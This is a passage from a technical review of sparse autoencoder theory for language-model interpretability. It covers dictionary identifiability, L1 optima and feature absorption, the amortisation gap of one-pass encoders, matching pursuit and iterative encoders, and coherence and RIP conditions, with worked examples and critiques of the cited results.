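and the aim is to choose Γ so that AᵀΓ²A is closer to the identity. Their rule gives more weight to coordinates that respond to few features. Since nobody knows which those are, they use a coordinate's variance as a proxy.

Reweighting can't repair the example above. In that example r = (0, 0.8, 0.8), so Ar is zero, and so is ΓAr for any weights. More generally, AᵀΓ²A has rank at most d, so it can't equal the identity when there are more than d features. Reweighting can only change how the SAE trades off errors that already show up in the reconstruction. It also relies on individual coordinates being meaningful, which is doubtful in layers where, as Elhage and colleagues noted, the choice of coordinates is arbitrary.

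On synthetic data with fairly dense features, the reweighted SAE estimated the true codes with lower error. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, reweighting raised an automatic interpretability score from 76.1% to 79.8%, averaged over 12 layers. The score measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent fires. A mixture of features can also be easy to describe, so a higher score is only indirect evidence of better recovery.

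### Merged features and dead latents

Even if the best solution is the right one, training may stop elsewhere. Tang and colleagues study this for SAEs and for related methods that predict one layer's activations from another's. They assume nonnegative features and atoms of length 1, and replace the loss with a sum of separate errors, one for each feature appearing alone:

Σᵢ Mᵢ‖aᵢ − Âσ(Eaᵢ)‖².

The weight Mᵢ grows with how often feature i appears alone and how strong it is. For independent features, the sum differs from the true loss by at most m²(1 − S)²C, where C is the largest squared error on any input. The bound comes from counting the pairs of features that could be active together.

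In their benchmark, m is 1,000 and S is 0.99, so about ten features are active at once. The bound is then 100C, which is no use because the loss can't exceed C. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor at moderate sparsity.

Their main structural result is that the approximate loss is piecewise biconvex. When the set of features that activate each latent is fixed, each latent's value is linear in the encoder weights. The reconstruction is then linear in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is also fixed. The squared error of a linear function is convex, so any local minimum of each of these two problems is a global minimum of that problem.

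Optimising the encoder and decoder together can still be difficult, because the loss may not be convex in both. In one dimension, with a single encoder weight u and decoder weight v, the loss is (1 − uv)². It is zero at (u, v) = (2, ½) and at (½, 2), but about 0.32 halfway between them.

A sparse autoencoder is at a partial minimum when changing only its encoder or only its decoder can't lower the loss. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features of equal weight and two latents. The first latent responds to both features and has the decoder vector (½, ½), while the second never activates (it is "dead"). This is a partial minimum with a loss of 1, although a loss of zero is possible.

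They go on to claim that such a minimum exists for every achievable arrangement in which each feature activates exactly one latent and some latent responds to several features, which is too strong. A single latent can only produce multiples of one direction, and the best direction is the one of greatest variance among its features, weighted by Mᵢ. If two perpendicular features have unequal weights, that direction is the atom of the heavier feature, so the merged solution is not a minimum and training would move the latent towards that atom. The proof mistakenly substitutes into the encoder's gradient an equation that holds for the decoder's. With equal weights, every direction between the atoms gives the same loss, so the example lies in a flat valley of the loss.

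Merging is a more serious risk when atoms overlap. For two equally weighted atoms at 60°, the best single direction is halfway between them, with a loss of ½. If the second latent's encoder gives a negative value for both features, its ReLU passes no gradient and a small change can't revive it. Training would be stuck with one mixed atom and one dead latent.

Restarting dead latents is a natural response, and researchers were already doing it before the theory. Tang and colleagues report that it lowered the final loss of an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B. This shows that training without restarts had stopped short of the best available loss, but not that the restarted latents found true features.

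They also propose feature anchoring, a penalty that holds some latents to directions the researcher already knows. On their benchmark, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and 16,000 latents, a TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the features with a similarity above 0.95. With anchoring, it recovered 87.6% of the features not used as anchors. Lowering k, the number of latents allowed to be active at once, had a larger effect. Without anchors, recovery rose from 86.7% at k = 128 to 93.9% at k = 64 and 100% at k = 32, so on these data a tighter limit was enough to remove the ambiguity.

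Some of the other benchmark results are hard to interpret. ReLU SAEs recovered no features in the main comparison, but their reported recovery rate with anchoring was 85.5% in one ablation. The average best similarity reported in that ablation was 0.292, which is too low for 85.5% of features to have passed the 0.95 threshold.

### Recovery by controlling how often latents fire

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a particular training procedure finds the true atoms. They first ask whether the data determine the atoms at all. Their conditions are:

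- every activation has at most k active features, where k stays constant as m grows
- a feature's average strength when active is not too small, relative to a code of length 1
- among the samples that contain one feature, the share that also contain any given other feature is far below 1/√m
- the atoms are nearly perpendicular.

The result doesn't require a probability distribution. If the data meet the conditions, they have a decomposition in which each atom is approximately a nonnegative combination of atoms from any other decomposition that meets the conditions. The combinations for different atoms use separate groups of atoms. If the two decompositions have equally many atoms, they match up to order and scale. The result allows a larger dictionary to split one feature into several, but the conditions exclude the simplest kinds of splitting. Near-copies of an atom wouldn't be nearly perpendicular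 to one another, as the conditions require, and pieces that always fire together would break the co-occurrence condition.

The key step of the proof is to show that the matrix of codes is approximately invertible, so that some linear combination of the samples isolates each atom. For example, if all active weights equal 1, averaging the samples that contain feature i gives aᵢ plus every other atom multiplied by the share of those samples in which it appears. These shares sum to at most k − 1, so if none exceeds ρ and the atoms are perpendicular, the unwanted part has a squared length of at most (k − 1)ρ. With k = 3 and ρ = 0.01, its length is at most about 0.14.

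For a million features, 1/√m is 0.001, so no feature may appear in as many as one in a thousand of the samples that contain another feature. Pairs like "court" and "contract" would break this condition, and "cat" and "animal" would break it completely.

The training procedure, called bias adaptation, replaces an L1 penalty or a TopK rule. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce reconstruction error, while a separate rule adjusts the encoder offsets. Each latent has a target frequency, and the algorithm periodically checks how often each one has fired. It lowers the offset of a latent that fires too often by a fraction of that latent's largest recent input, and raises the offset of a latent that almost never fires. Because some features are common and others rare, the practical version splits the latents into groups, ten by default, with targets from 10% down to 0.1%.

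The recovery theorem covers a simpler version with one group, a fixed negative offset, a smooth activation function and random Gaussian atoms. It also takes the limit in which the SAE's output is tiny. The latents then stop influencing one another, and each step moves a latent's vector towards a weighted sum of the samples that activate it most. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. With enough random latents, at least one starts unusually close to each atom.
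2. The offset filters out most samples that don't contain that latent's feature.
3. The remaining samples pull the latent towards the atom, and the closer it gets, the better the filter works.
4. After a constant number of steps, the cosine similarity between the latent's vector and the atom is close to 1.

The features must also occur about equally often, up to logarithmic factors. The number of latents required is at least about

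m^(1 + 1/(2h²)),

where h is the strength a feature reaches in a reasonable share of the samples that contain it. If k features are always active with equal strength, h is 1/√k and the exponent is 1 + k/2. For m = 256 and k = 3, this gives about a million latents. For a million features with ten active, it gives 10³⁶. Samples in which one feature dominates raise h and can make the requirement much smaller.

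In simulations with ordinary output scale, far fewer latents were enough. Chen and colleagues explain that once one latent has learned an atom, the atom's contribution disappears from the reconstruction error, so learning it again in another latent reduces the loss less. This effect is absent in the theorem's limit. With m = 256 features in 48 dimensions and 2,048 latents, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√m, about 6%, which supports the identifiability condition.

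They then trained the grouped version with 66,000 latents on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1,536-dimensional activations. It reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK at the same sparsity, and better than training with an L1 penalty. Its atoms were more repeatable across random seeds than TopK's, but less repeatable than those from L1 training in three of four comparisons. These results support the method as a practical alternative but don't test the theorem, because nobody knows the true atoms and the conditions on co-occurrence and width were not checked.

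### What an L1 penalty will not keep

Dorrell studies dictionaries that minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty, with unit-length atoms and nonnegative codes. He allows any set of activations, whether or not they came from sparse features, and no encoder limits the codes. He looks for conditions that every optimum must satisfy, following the approach Gribonval and Schnass used for square dictionaries.

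For latents i and j with an angle θ between their atoms, one consequence is

1 − cos θ ≤ (largest value of latent j while i is off) / (average value of latent j over all samples).

If latent j never fires while i is off, the right-hand side is zero and the two atoms must be identical. So an optimal dictionary can't contain both a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that fires only when "dog" does.

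Suppose the atoms for "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular, and a text about labradors has weight 1 on each. If we tilt the labrador atom slightly towards the dog atom, by adding ε times the dog atom and rescaling to length 1, the text needs weight 1 − ε on "dog" and √(1 + ε²) on the new atom. The total weight falls from 2 to about 2 − ε and the reconstruction stays perfect, so the loss falls. Texts about other dogs are unaffected. A text with "labrador" but no "dog" would need a negative weight on "dog", which isn't allowed, but there are no such texts.

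When one feature never occurs without another, the uniqueness theorems leave more than one possible dictionary. Minimising the L1 penalty selects the one with the least total activation, in which the two latents don't fire together, even if the network stores the two features as separate directions. This is one explanation of absorption, where a general latent fails to fire on some of its specific cases.

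The full condition considers all the other latents at once. Dorrell perturbs one latent's activity by adding a small mixture of the others', shifts the result to keep it nonnegative, and compares the change in reconstruction with the change in penalty. No such perturbation lowers the loss if and only if the vector of negative cosines lies in the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the other latents' normalised activity while this latent is off. Independent sparse features easily meet this condition. Mutually exclusive features with perpendicular atoms also meet it, as long as sometimes none of them is active.

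A similar condition limits which features an optimal dictionary can leave out. A left-out feature can stay in the reconstruction error if it varies widely while each latent is off. If "labrador" is missing and appears only with "dog", the "dog" atom has to absorb part of the "labrador" direction.

Minimising the L1 penalty also need not produce reusable atoms when there are many latents. In the earlier example with texts that mention a cat and a car, the activation (3.2, 1.6) needed a total weight of 4 from the two true atoms. A single atom pointing in the activation's direction needs a weight of only 3.58, the activation's length. With enough latents, the optimum can therefore have a separate atom for each distinct direction in the data, measured from a learned centre. Increasing the width eventually moves the optimum away from the true dictionary, even when the data are sparse sums of the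 true atoms.

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Among 3,700 frequently active latents, none of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition on text like the training data. He found violations when he applied the same SAE to German, French or code, or to layers far from the one it was trained on. There were 146 violations at layer 4, four layers before the training layer.

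The test is easy to pass, since one token with latent j on and i off can be enough. The absence of nested pairs is still what the theory predicts, but it is not evidence that GPT-2 has no nested features, because an L1 penalty would remove such pairs from the dictionary whether or not the network had them.

### Whether the results conflict

The positive and negative results use different losses and mean different things by recovery.

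| Work | Loss | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Reconstruction | One active feature at a time, no positive overlaps | True atoms and codes are a minimiser |
| Tang and colleagues | Reconstruction | One active feature at a time | Wrong atoms can also have zero loss |
| Chen and colleagues | Reconstruction, with a fixed offset | Rare co-occurrence, random atoms, very many latents | Training finds the true directions |
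| Dorrell | Reconstruction and L1 | None about how the data arose | Conditions that every optimum meets |

The only direct contradiction is over uniqueness. Cui and colleagues claim that the minimiser is unique, while Tang and colleagues find several. The rotated atoms show that Tang and colleagues are right for a loss that contains only reconstruction error. The claim that the true atoms are among the minimisers still holds.

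Codes can fail while atoms succeed, so the shrunken features in the first paper are compatible with the recovery theorem in the third, which promises only directions. That theorem also isn't a statement about the minimum of the loss. It follows a specific algorithm from random starting points, and its success depends on the offset and on having enough latents. A different algorithm could lower the same reconstruction error and end up with rotated atoms. (Song and colleagues' uniqueness theorem for TopK SAEs depends on sparse codes as well, and comes up with the encoder in the next section.)

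The theories agree most closely on nested features. Chen and colleagues exclude them by assuming a limit on co-occurrence, and Dorrell shows that an L1 optimum can't represent them as separate latents. If a network stores "dog" and "labrador" as two directions that are active together, neither the positive theorem nor a perfectly optimised L1 loss is a reason to expect both directions in the dictionary.

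## Whether a one-pass encoder can find the right code

An SAE computes each code in a single pass, whereas basis pursuit solves a new optimization problem for every activation. This matters because the uniqueness theorems cover only codes that are sparse and reproduce the data, and a one-pass encoder may be unable to compute such codes even when they exist.

### The round-trip property

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply Hillar and Sommer's theorem to TopK SAEs. They conclude that any two TopK SAEs trained on the same data learn the same dictionary, up to permutation and scaling, if:

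- every code is k-sparse, which TopK guarantees
- the SAE reconstructs the activations exactly
- the data include enough samples on every set of k atoms
- encoding undoes decoding, so that decoding any k-sparse code and encoding the result returns the same code.

They call the last condition the round-trip property and use it to prove that the learned dictionary meets the spark condition. If two different k-sparse codes gave the same activation, the encoder would have to return both codes for one input, which is impossible.

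An overcomplete SAE can't have the round-trip property when k is 2 or more. Let W be the encoder matrix and Â the decoder, and let G = WÂ, an m × m matrix whose entry Gᵢⱼ measures how strongly feature j drives latent i. Consider codes in which only features i and j are active. TopK doesn't change the values it keeps, so the input to latent i has to equal xᵢ whatever the value of xⱼ. This requires Gᵢᵢ = 1 and Gᵢⱼ = 0. Since the property covers every pair of features, G has to be the identity matrix, which has rank m. But the activation between decoder and encoder has only d dimensions, so the rank of G is at most d, which is less than m. Offsets don't help, because a constant can't cancel interference that varies with xⱼ.

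Suppose the encoder uses the three atoms at 120° as its weights. It returns the code (1, 0, 0) correctly, but it returns (½, ½, 0) for (1, 1, 0) because each active atom reduces the other's latent by ½. Doubling the encoder's weights corrects the second code but turns the first into (2, 0, 0). The activation determines the code as long as the code's entries are nonnegative and at most two features are active, but no one-pass encoder can compute it in every case.

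When k = 1, no two features are active together, so the off-diagonal entries of G no longer have to be zero. If the atoms have length 1 and no two are parallel, the active feature's latent always has the largest value, and a TopK encoder that uses the atoms as its weights returns every code exactly.

Song and colleagues also argue that training can establish the round-trip property. The property follows if reconstruction is exact and every k-sparse code is the encoder's output for some training activation. By the rank argument, these two conditions can't both hold for an overcomplete SAE with k of 2 or more. Such an SAE can't exactly reconstruct even a finite dataset that satisfies Hillar and Sommer's random-weight theorem. Any exact k-sparse reconstruction of that dataset must use the true codes, up to order and scale, and k + 1 random samples on every support are enough to force G to be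 the identity, which the rank argument rules out.

The theorem is correct, but no overcomplete SAE with several active latents satisfies its conditions. Such an SAE may still learn the right dictionary. Almost every dictionary meets the spark condition for k up to d/2, whatever encoder is used with it. In a small synthetic test by Song and colleagues, the atoms of TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true atoms.

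### The amortisation gap

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) use a rank argument in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* to prove that a one-pass encoder, made of one linear map and a nonlinearity, can't recover every sparse code that basis pursuit can. They call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. They assume that the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property and that up to k features can be active in any combination, with k at least 2.

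Their proof covers ReLU encoders without offsets. The slightly more general version above requires only that an active latent pass on its value unchanged, so it also covers offsets, TopK and JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Other strictly increasing activation functions don't help either, because the output of latent i would still change with xⱼ unless Gᵢⱼ were zero.

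The theorem depends on every pair of features occurring together. In the earlier example with "warm", "cold", "loud" and "quiet", four features share two dimensions and two can be active at once, yet the one-pass encoder is exact. Warm and cold never occur together, so their atoms can point in opposite directions without causing an error.

It is also a worst-case result about exact weights. O'Neill and colleagues explain that it doesn't contradict earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders recover the support with high probability, which hold for random codes and an encoder that starts close to the true dictionary. Vompa's result for one fixed support, from an earlier section, is also of this kind. An encoder can also activate the right latents with slightly wrong weights, as in the 120° example. These errors do little harm if a researcher only wants to know which features are present.

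The rank of G gives a lower bound on the typical error. If the diagonal entries are all 1, the average squared off-diagonal entry is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), as in the Welch bound. Suppose k random features are active with weights of ±1. The interference in an active latent then has a root-mean-square size of at least

√((k − 1)(m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

This is about 9% of the true weight for 32 active features out of a million in 4,096 dimensions, and 37% for three active features out of 16 in eight dimensions. Small synthetic tests can therefore make the gap look more serious than it is in a large model.

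O'Neill and colleagues used those smaller numbers for most of their synthetic experiments. They scored each method by matching latents to true features one to one and averaging the absolute correlations. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the one-pass encoder. The gap was slightly larger in a test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which optimises each code separately, predicted the codes over 10% better than the SAE.

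Part of sparse coding's lead may come from the signs of the weights. The true weights were Gaussian, so half of them were negative, but a ReLU latent can't be negative. Even a latent that perfectly recovered the positive part of such a feature would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with the whole feature. The comparison with the hidden-layer encoder is fairer if that encoder also ends in a ReLU, as the paper's formula suggests.

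O'Neill and colleagues also trained three kinds of encoder on GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 latents. The hidden-layer encoder had a lower normalised reconstruction error than the SAE (0.055 against 0.061) with fewer latents active on average (31 against 36). To score interpretability, they asked one instance of GPT-4o to describe a latent and another to predict from the description which texts would activate it. The median score was 0.83 for the hidden-layer encoder and about 0.6 for both the SAE and an iterative sparse coding method. The iterative method's inference is more accurate in principle, but its features were no clearer than the SAE's in this test, although O'Neill and colleagues say they had not tuned it well.

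### New combinations of familiar features

An encoder fitted to one set of texts may rely on which features tend to occur together there. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this by withholding some combinations of features from training. In their synthetic data, feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half during testing. A classifier then predicted from the codes whether feature 1 was above 0.5. An encoder that had learned to infer feature 1 partly from the features it occurred with in training would fail this test.

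They compared SAEs with FISTA, an algorithm that solves for each code separately by minimising

½‖y − Ax‖² + λ‖x‖₁.

At each step, FISTA adjusts all the weights to lower the reconstruction error, then moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero if the weight would change sign. A momentum term speeds this up. The combinations in the training data affect FISTA only through the dictionary, if it was learned from them.

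With the true dictionary, FISTA identified feature 1 correctly in about 97% of held-out cases, even with 10,000 features, so the superposed activations contained enough information to identify it. To find out what went wrong in the SAEs, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They also learned a separate dictionary by alternating FISTA with dictionary updates.

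| Dictionary | Method for the codes | Typical correlation with the true codes |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | At least 0.95 |
| Learned by alternating with FISTA | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95, falling to about 0.3 with 10,000 features |
| Learned by an SAE | The SAE's encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | 0.15 to 0.4 |

Replacing the encoder made little difference, so they conclude that the dictionary is the larger problem. Its atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, and no method of inference can compensate for that. Changing λ over three orders of magnitude didn't alter the conclusion.

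The TopK SAE was an exception in small problems, where its encoder seems to have been a bigger problem than its dictionary. With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA with those atoms reached a correlation of about 0.87 on held-out combinations. But only about half of the latents that the SAE's own encoder activated were correct, and in a separate test with 100 features, the SAE's codes never exceeded a correlation of about 0.45. That test had ten active features in 47 dimensions, where the lower bound on interference for random signs is 32%.

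More data didn't help the SAEs in that test. The alternating method improved from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 samples, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse.

Too little data may explain much of the failure with many features. With 5,000 features, both the SAEs and the alternating method learned atoms whose cosine similarity to the true ones was only about 0.2 to 0.35. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call scalable dictionary learning the key open problem, but they kept the number of training samples at 5,000 as the number of features grew. With ten active features per sample, each of the 5,000 atoms occurred in only about ten samples. Even with 100 features, the alternating method did poorly at about ten samples per atom and needed about 100 per atom to succeed.

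Klindt and colleagues suggested that poor inference in SAEs might explain why, despite the uniqueness theorems, different models don't yield the same features. The results from replacing encoders suggest that correcting inference after training wouldn't usually be enough. A weak encoder may still partly cause the wrong atoms, because an SAE learns its dictionary through its encoder. In synthetic tests by O'Neill and colleagues, replacing the one-pass encoder with sparse coding or an encoder with a hidden layer improved the learned dictionary by about 10%.

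Nobody knows the true codes for real activations, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how well classifiers worked on each method's codes. They used eight text-classification datasets, covering subjects such as news categories, product reviews and programming languages.

| Average accuracy | Pythia-70M, 2,048 latents | Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
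| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| FISTA codes, with a dictionary learned by alternation | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six, but its average lead over the raw activations was small, under 0.2 percentage points in both models. The Pythia methods had only 50,000 tokens of training text, against 406 million for the GPT-2 encoders of O'Neill and colleagues, so the SAE may have been undertrained. The test didn't withhold any combinations of features, because no public benchmark does so for natural text. It shows that solving for each code is feasible with 16,384 latents, but not whether SAEs fail on new combinations in real models, or whether the dictionary would cause such failures.

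### Encoders with several steps

The rank argument doesn't apply to an encoder that corrects its first guess. Such an encoder can compute the residual, the part of the activation that the guess doesn't reconstruct, and use it to change the code. The residual depends on which latents were active in the guess, so the whole calculation isn't a single linear map followed by a threshold.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) builds an SAE around matching pursuit, an older greedy algorithm. At each step the encoder chooses the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, uses that inner product as the atom's weight, and subtracts the atom's contribution. The new residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, so the encoder doesn't count the same part of the activation again when it considers a similar atom.

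For example, if the cat atom (1, 0) and the car atom (0.6, 0.8) from the first section have true weights 2 and 1, the activation is (2.6, 0.8).

| Method | Weight on cat | Weight on car |
|---|---|---|
| True code | 2 | 1 |
| Inner products with the atoms, in one pass | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 2.6 | 0.64 |
| FISTA with λ = 0.1 | 1.94 | 0.94 |

With only two atoms in two dimensions, a one-pass encoder with different weights could be exact, so the example only shows how each method treats the overlap. Matching pursuit assigns cat some of the weight that belongs to car, and then assigns car too little. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that matching pursuit never revises a weight it has set or removes an atom it chose by mistake. FISTA adjusts both weights together, and its remaining error comes from the L1 penalty. Orthogonal matching pursuit recalculates all the chosen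 weights after every step, and would return exactly 2 and 1 here.

The greedy order suits features arranged in a hierarchy. Costa and colleagues built a tree of features in which atoms on different levels were perpendicular, while atoms on the same level could overlap. Of the SAEs they compared, only the matching pursuit version reproduced both patterns. It can choose a general feature first and then find a more specific one in the residual. They also note that each extra step can only lower the reconstruction error, so a researcher can change the number of active latents after training. A companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reports that the method also handled overlapping atoms better than one-pass SAEs did in small experiments on handwritten digit images.

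Vompa proposes an alternative called IHT-SAE, after iterative hard thresholding. It starts from an ordinary TopK code, adds a multiple of Âᵀ(y − Âx̂) to the code, and again keeps only the k largest values. Repeating this update lets it drop wrongly activated latents, and the number of repetitions doesn't have to match the number of active features. He compared the methods on Qwen3-4B, a language model, and CLIP, a model of images and captions, allowing 32 active latents. The table gives the increase in each model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation, averaged over three training runs.

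| Encoder | Qwen3-4B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| IHT, 4 steps | 0.098 | 0.029 |
| IHT, 16 steps | 0.132 | 0.026 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.041 | 0.020 |

Matching pursuit did best on both models, using about as much compute as 16 IHT steps. On Qwen, additional IHT steps worsened the result. Vompa attributes the difference to the sizes of the weights. In Qwen a few weights are very large, and a greedy method can subtract those first, whereas the weights in CLIP are more even. Explained variance hardly distinguished the encoders on Qwen. They all explained about 99.9% of the variance, but their effects on the model's predictions differed by a factor of three.

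These scores don't show which encoder is closest to the true codes. A more powerful encoder could also extract features that the network can't use, as Bricken and colleagues feared. Vompa argues instead that transformers can perform iterative sparse inference over several layers, so a language model could in principle use features that a one-pass encoder can't recover. He calls the connection to real language models speculative. Testing it would require intervening on features that only an iterative encoder finds.

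## Whether learned dictionaries are well enough conditioned

The dictionary limits how accurately any encoder can recover a code. A dictionary is well conditioned if small sets of its atoms are far from linearly dependent, so that small errors in an activation cause only small errors in its code. Whether trained dictionaries are well conditioned depends partly on the number of dimensions d, atoms m and active latents k. A typical small SAE has d = 768, m = 4,096 and k = 40.

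### Spark and coherence at a real size

A generic dictionary of this size has spark 769, so it meets the spark condition for k up to 384. That is almost ten times what the SAE needs, but the spark condition does not account for noise.

Mutual coherence gives a much smaller limit. By the Welch bound, μ is at least √(3,328/(768 × 4,095)), or 0.0325, so the condition k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 can hold only up to k = 15 for any dictionary of this size. Reaching k = 40 would require μ below 1/79, or about 0.013. For random atoms, the largest overlap among the 8.4 million pairs is typically about 0.19, far above the Welch bound, so the condition holds only up to k = 3.

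Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, scaled the older K-SVD algorithm up to millions of activations and used the same condition to guide its design. They found that K-SVD produces highly coherent dictionaries by default. They also call coherence a "blunt instrument" because it depends only on the worst pair of atoms, and they suggest studying RIP instead. Adding dimensions raises the certified k only slowly. Even in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, their main test model, the best possible dictionary of 4,096 atoms would be certified only up to k = 36.

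The Babel function is a finer measure. Its value at r is the largest sum of absolute overlaps between any one atom and r others. Tropp proved that orthogonal matching pursuit recovers every k-sparse code if the values at r = k and r = k − 1 total less than 1. For 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions and k = 40, they total about 8.

All these measures cover the whole dictionary, including combinations of atoms that never occur. This can matter because overlap across the whole dictionary can differ from overlap among the atoms that activate together. On vision models, *From Flat to Hierarchical* found that the overlaps between atoms cluster tightly around zero in standard SAEs and spread more widely in the matching pursuit SAE. But *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* found that the atoms the matching pursuit SAE activates together overlap less.

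RIP applies to every set of 2k = 80 atoms, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ such sets, too many to check. A typical set of 80 random atoms multiplies the squared length of a code by between 0.46 and 1.75, which gives δ ≈ 0.75. This is below 1, so the atoms in a typical set are safely independent. But it is well above 0.414, the level below which the classical theorem guarantees that basis pursuit works, and the worst sets have an even larger δ.

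### Checking only the supports that occur

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, therefore requires RIP only for combinations of atoms that the SAE uses. Its approximate RIP combines the supports of any two activations' codes into one set and applies the usual RIP inequality, with a constant δ, only to codes on such sets. The condition has to cover combined supports because two similar atoms can be confused with each other even if they are never active together. Any guarantee applies only to the kind of data that produced the supports, so a text with a new combination of features might have an ambiguous code.

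To measure the condition, they take the inner products of the atoms in S, which form a matrix G with eigenvalues λᵢ. If the atoms were perpendicular, every eigenvalue would be 1. The measure is the average of (λᵢ − 1)² over the set:

R(S) = tr(G²)/|S| − 1.

For unit-length atoms, R equals |S| − 1 times the average squared overlap between two different atoms in S. Random atoms have an average squared overlap of 1/768, so R should be about 79/768, or 0.103. In a synthetic test with random true atoms, the measured values of R were between 0.098 and 0.106.

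A TopK SAE trained on Pythia-160M scored 0.183. The average squared overlap between its atoms is therefore 78% larger than for random atoms, and the root-mean-square overlap is 0.048 instead of 0.036. The dictionary is worse conditioned than a random one, though not drastically. The Welch argument also sets a lower bound on the average squared overlap over all pairs, which *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) calls mean self-coherence, so no dictionary of this size can average below 0.084 on random sets of 80 atoms.

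Since δ is the largest deviation of any eigenvalue from 1, it can't be smaller than the root-mean-square deviation, √R. For the TopK SAE, δ is therefore at least √0.183, or about 0.43, so its dictionary fails the classical condition for basis pursuit even on the sets that were measured. But a low R doesn't show that δ is low. If 80 atoms are all perpendicular to one another except for two that are identical, R is only 0.025, far lower than for random atoms, yet δ is 1 and no solver can distinguish the two identical atoms.

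The measured sets also differ slightly from those in the definition. To save computation, Nelson and colleagues take the 80 latents with the largest values for a single activation, before the SAE discards all but 40. They expect the corresponding atoms to overlap strongly, which should make the test hard, but the combined supports of two real activations could be worse.

### The near-uniqueness theorem

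Their main theorem compares two SAEs trained on the same data. It requires that:

- both SAEs reconstruct every activation to within ε
- both dictionaries have approximate RIP with the same δ below 1
- for every atom, there are two observed supports that have only that atom in common
- on each observed support, the weights vary enough to have a positive density over some region.

The two dictionaries then match up to order and sign, with corresponding atoms at most

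4√k(1 + 2/α)ε/(ζ√(1 − δ))

apart. Here α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²) reflects how well separated the spans of different supports are, and ζ measures how varied the codes on one support are. The codes also match, with an error proportional to ε. The proof follows the same route as Hillar and Sommer's, matching spans first and then intersecting them to find the atoms.

Although the theorem is about two trained SAEs, its proof doesn't depend on where the second dictionary came from. If the true features met the same conditions, with the same m and k, they could replace the second SAE, and the theorem would show that the first SAE had found them. Nelson and colleagues don't claim this for real models, where nobody can check whether the true features meet those conditions.

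After the paper was accepted at a conference, they formalised the argument in the proof checker Lean with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found that one assumption was too weak. The proof needs k varied codes from activations that share a support in both SAEs, but the original assumption guaranteed a shared support in only one. The density requirement above fixes this. Lean has checked that the dictionaries match and that the error bounds hold, but the step from the density requirement to a varied set of codes has only an ordinary written proof. They also found that two of the original assumptions were unnecessary.

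The limit on ε is the main obstacle to applying the theorem. It has to satisfy

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α/(8√k(α + 2)).

For activations of length 1, ζ can't be much larger than 1/√(1 − δ), so the limit is largest when δ = 0, where it equals 1/(24√k), or 0.0066 for k = 40. The TopK SAE on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.41, about 60 times the limit. The theorem also requires the limit to hold for every activation, not just on average.

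The guaranteed value of ζ is also far smaller than in this best case. The proof has to allow for the possibility that the second SAE splits the activations on one support among any of its 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible supports, so at this size it guarantees only a value below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰. As with Garfinkle and Hillar's constant, this probably reflects the proof more than the SAEs. In synthetic tests, trained SAEs agreed almost perfectly with a typical error of 0.03, which is outside the theorem's range.

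### A dictionary that cannot determine its codes

Nelson and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem. For at least one dictionary, every continuous k-sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that assigns different supports to some activations.

The construction puts all the atoms in a k-dimensional space. For k = 2, the atoms could include the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The activation (3, 3) is then 3 times the first plus 3 times the second, and also the sum of the other two. Two SAEs with this same dictionary could therefore decompose the same activation into different features.

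This theorem shows that a stable dictionary isn't enough for stable codes. It proves only that some bad dictionary exists, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that SAEs are provably "highly unstable". In the construction for k = 40, all 4,096 atoms would lie in 40 of the 768 dimensions, and there is no reason to expect a trained dictionary to look like that. We would have to measure trained dictionaries to know how close they come.

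### Similar dictionaries with different codes

Nelson and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M and on DINOv2, a vision model, with several random seeds each:

- TopK, the standard version
- AbsTopK, which keeps the 40 latents with the largest absolute values, so that weights can be negative
- iSAE, which is AbsTopK with R added to the loss as a penalty
- iSAE-ME, which also has an encoder with five steps.

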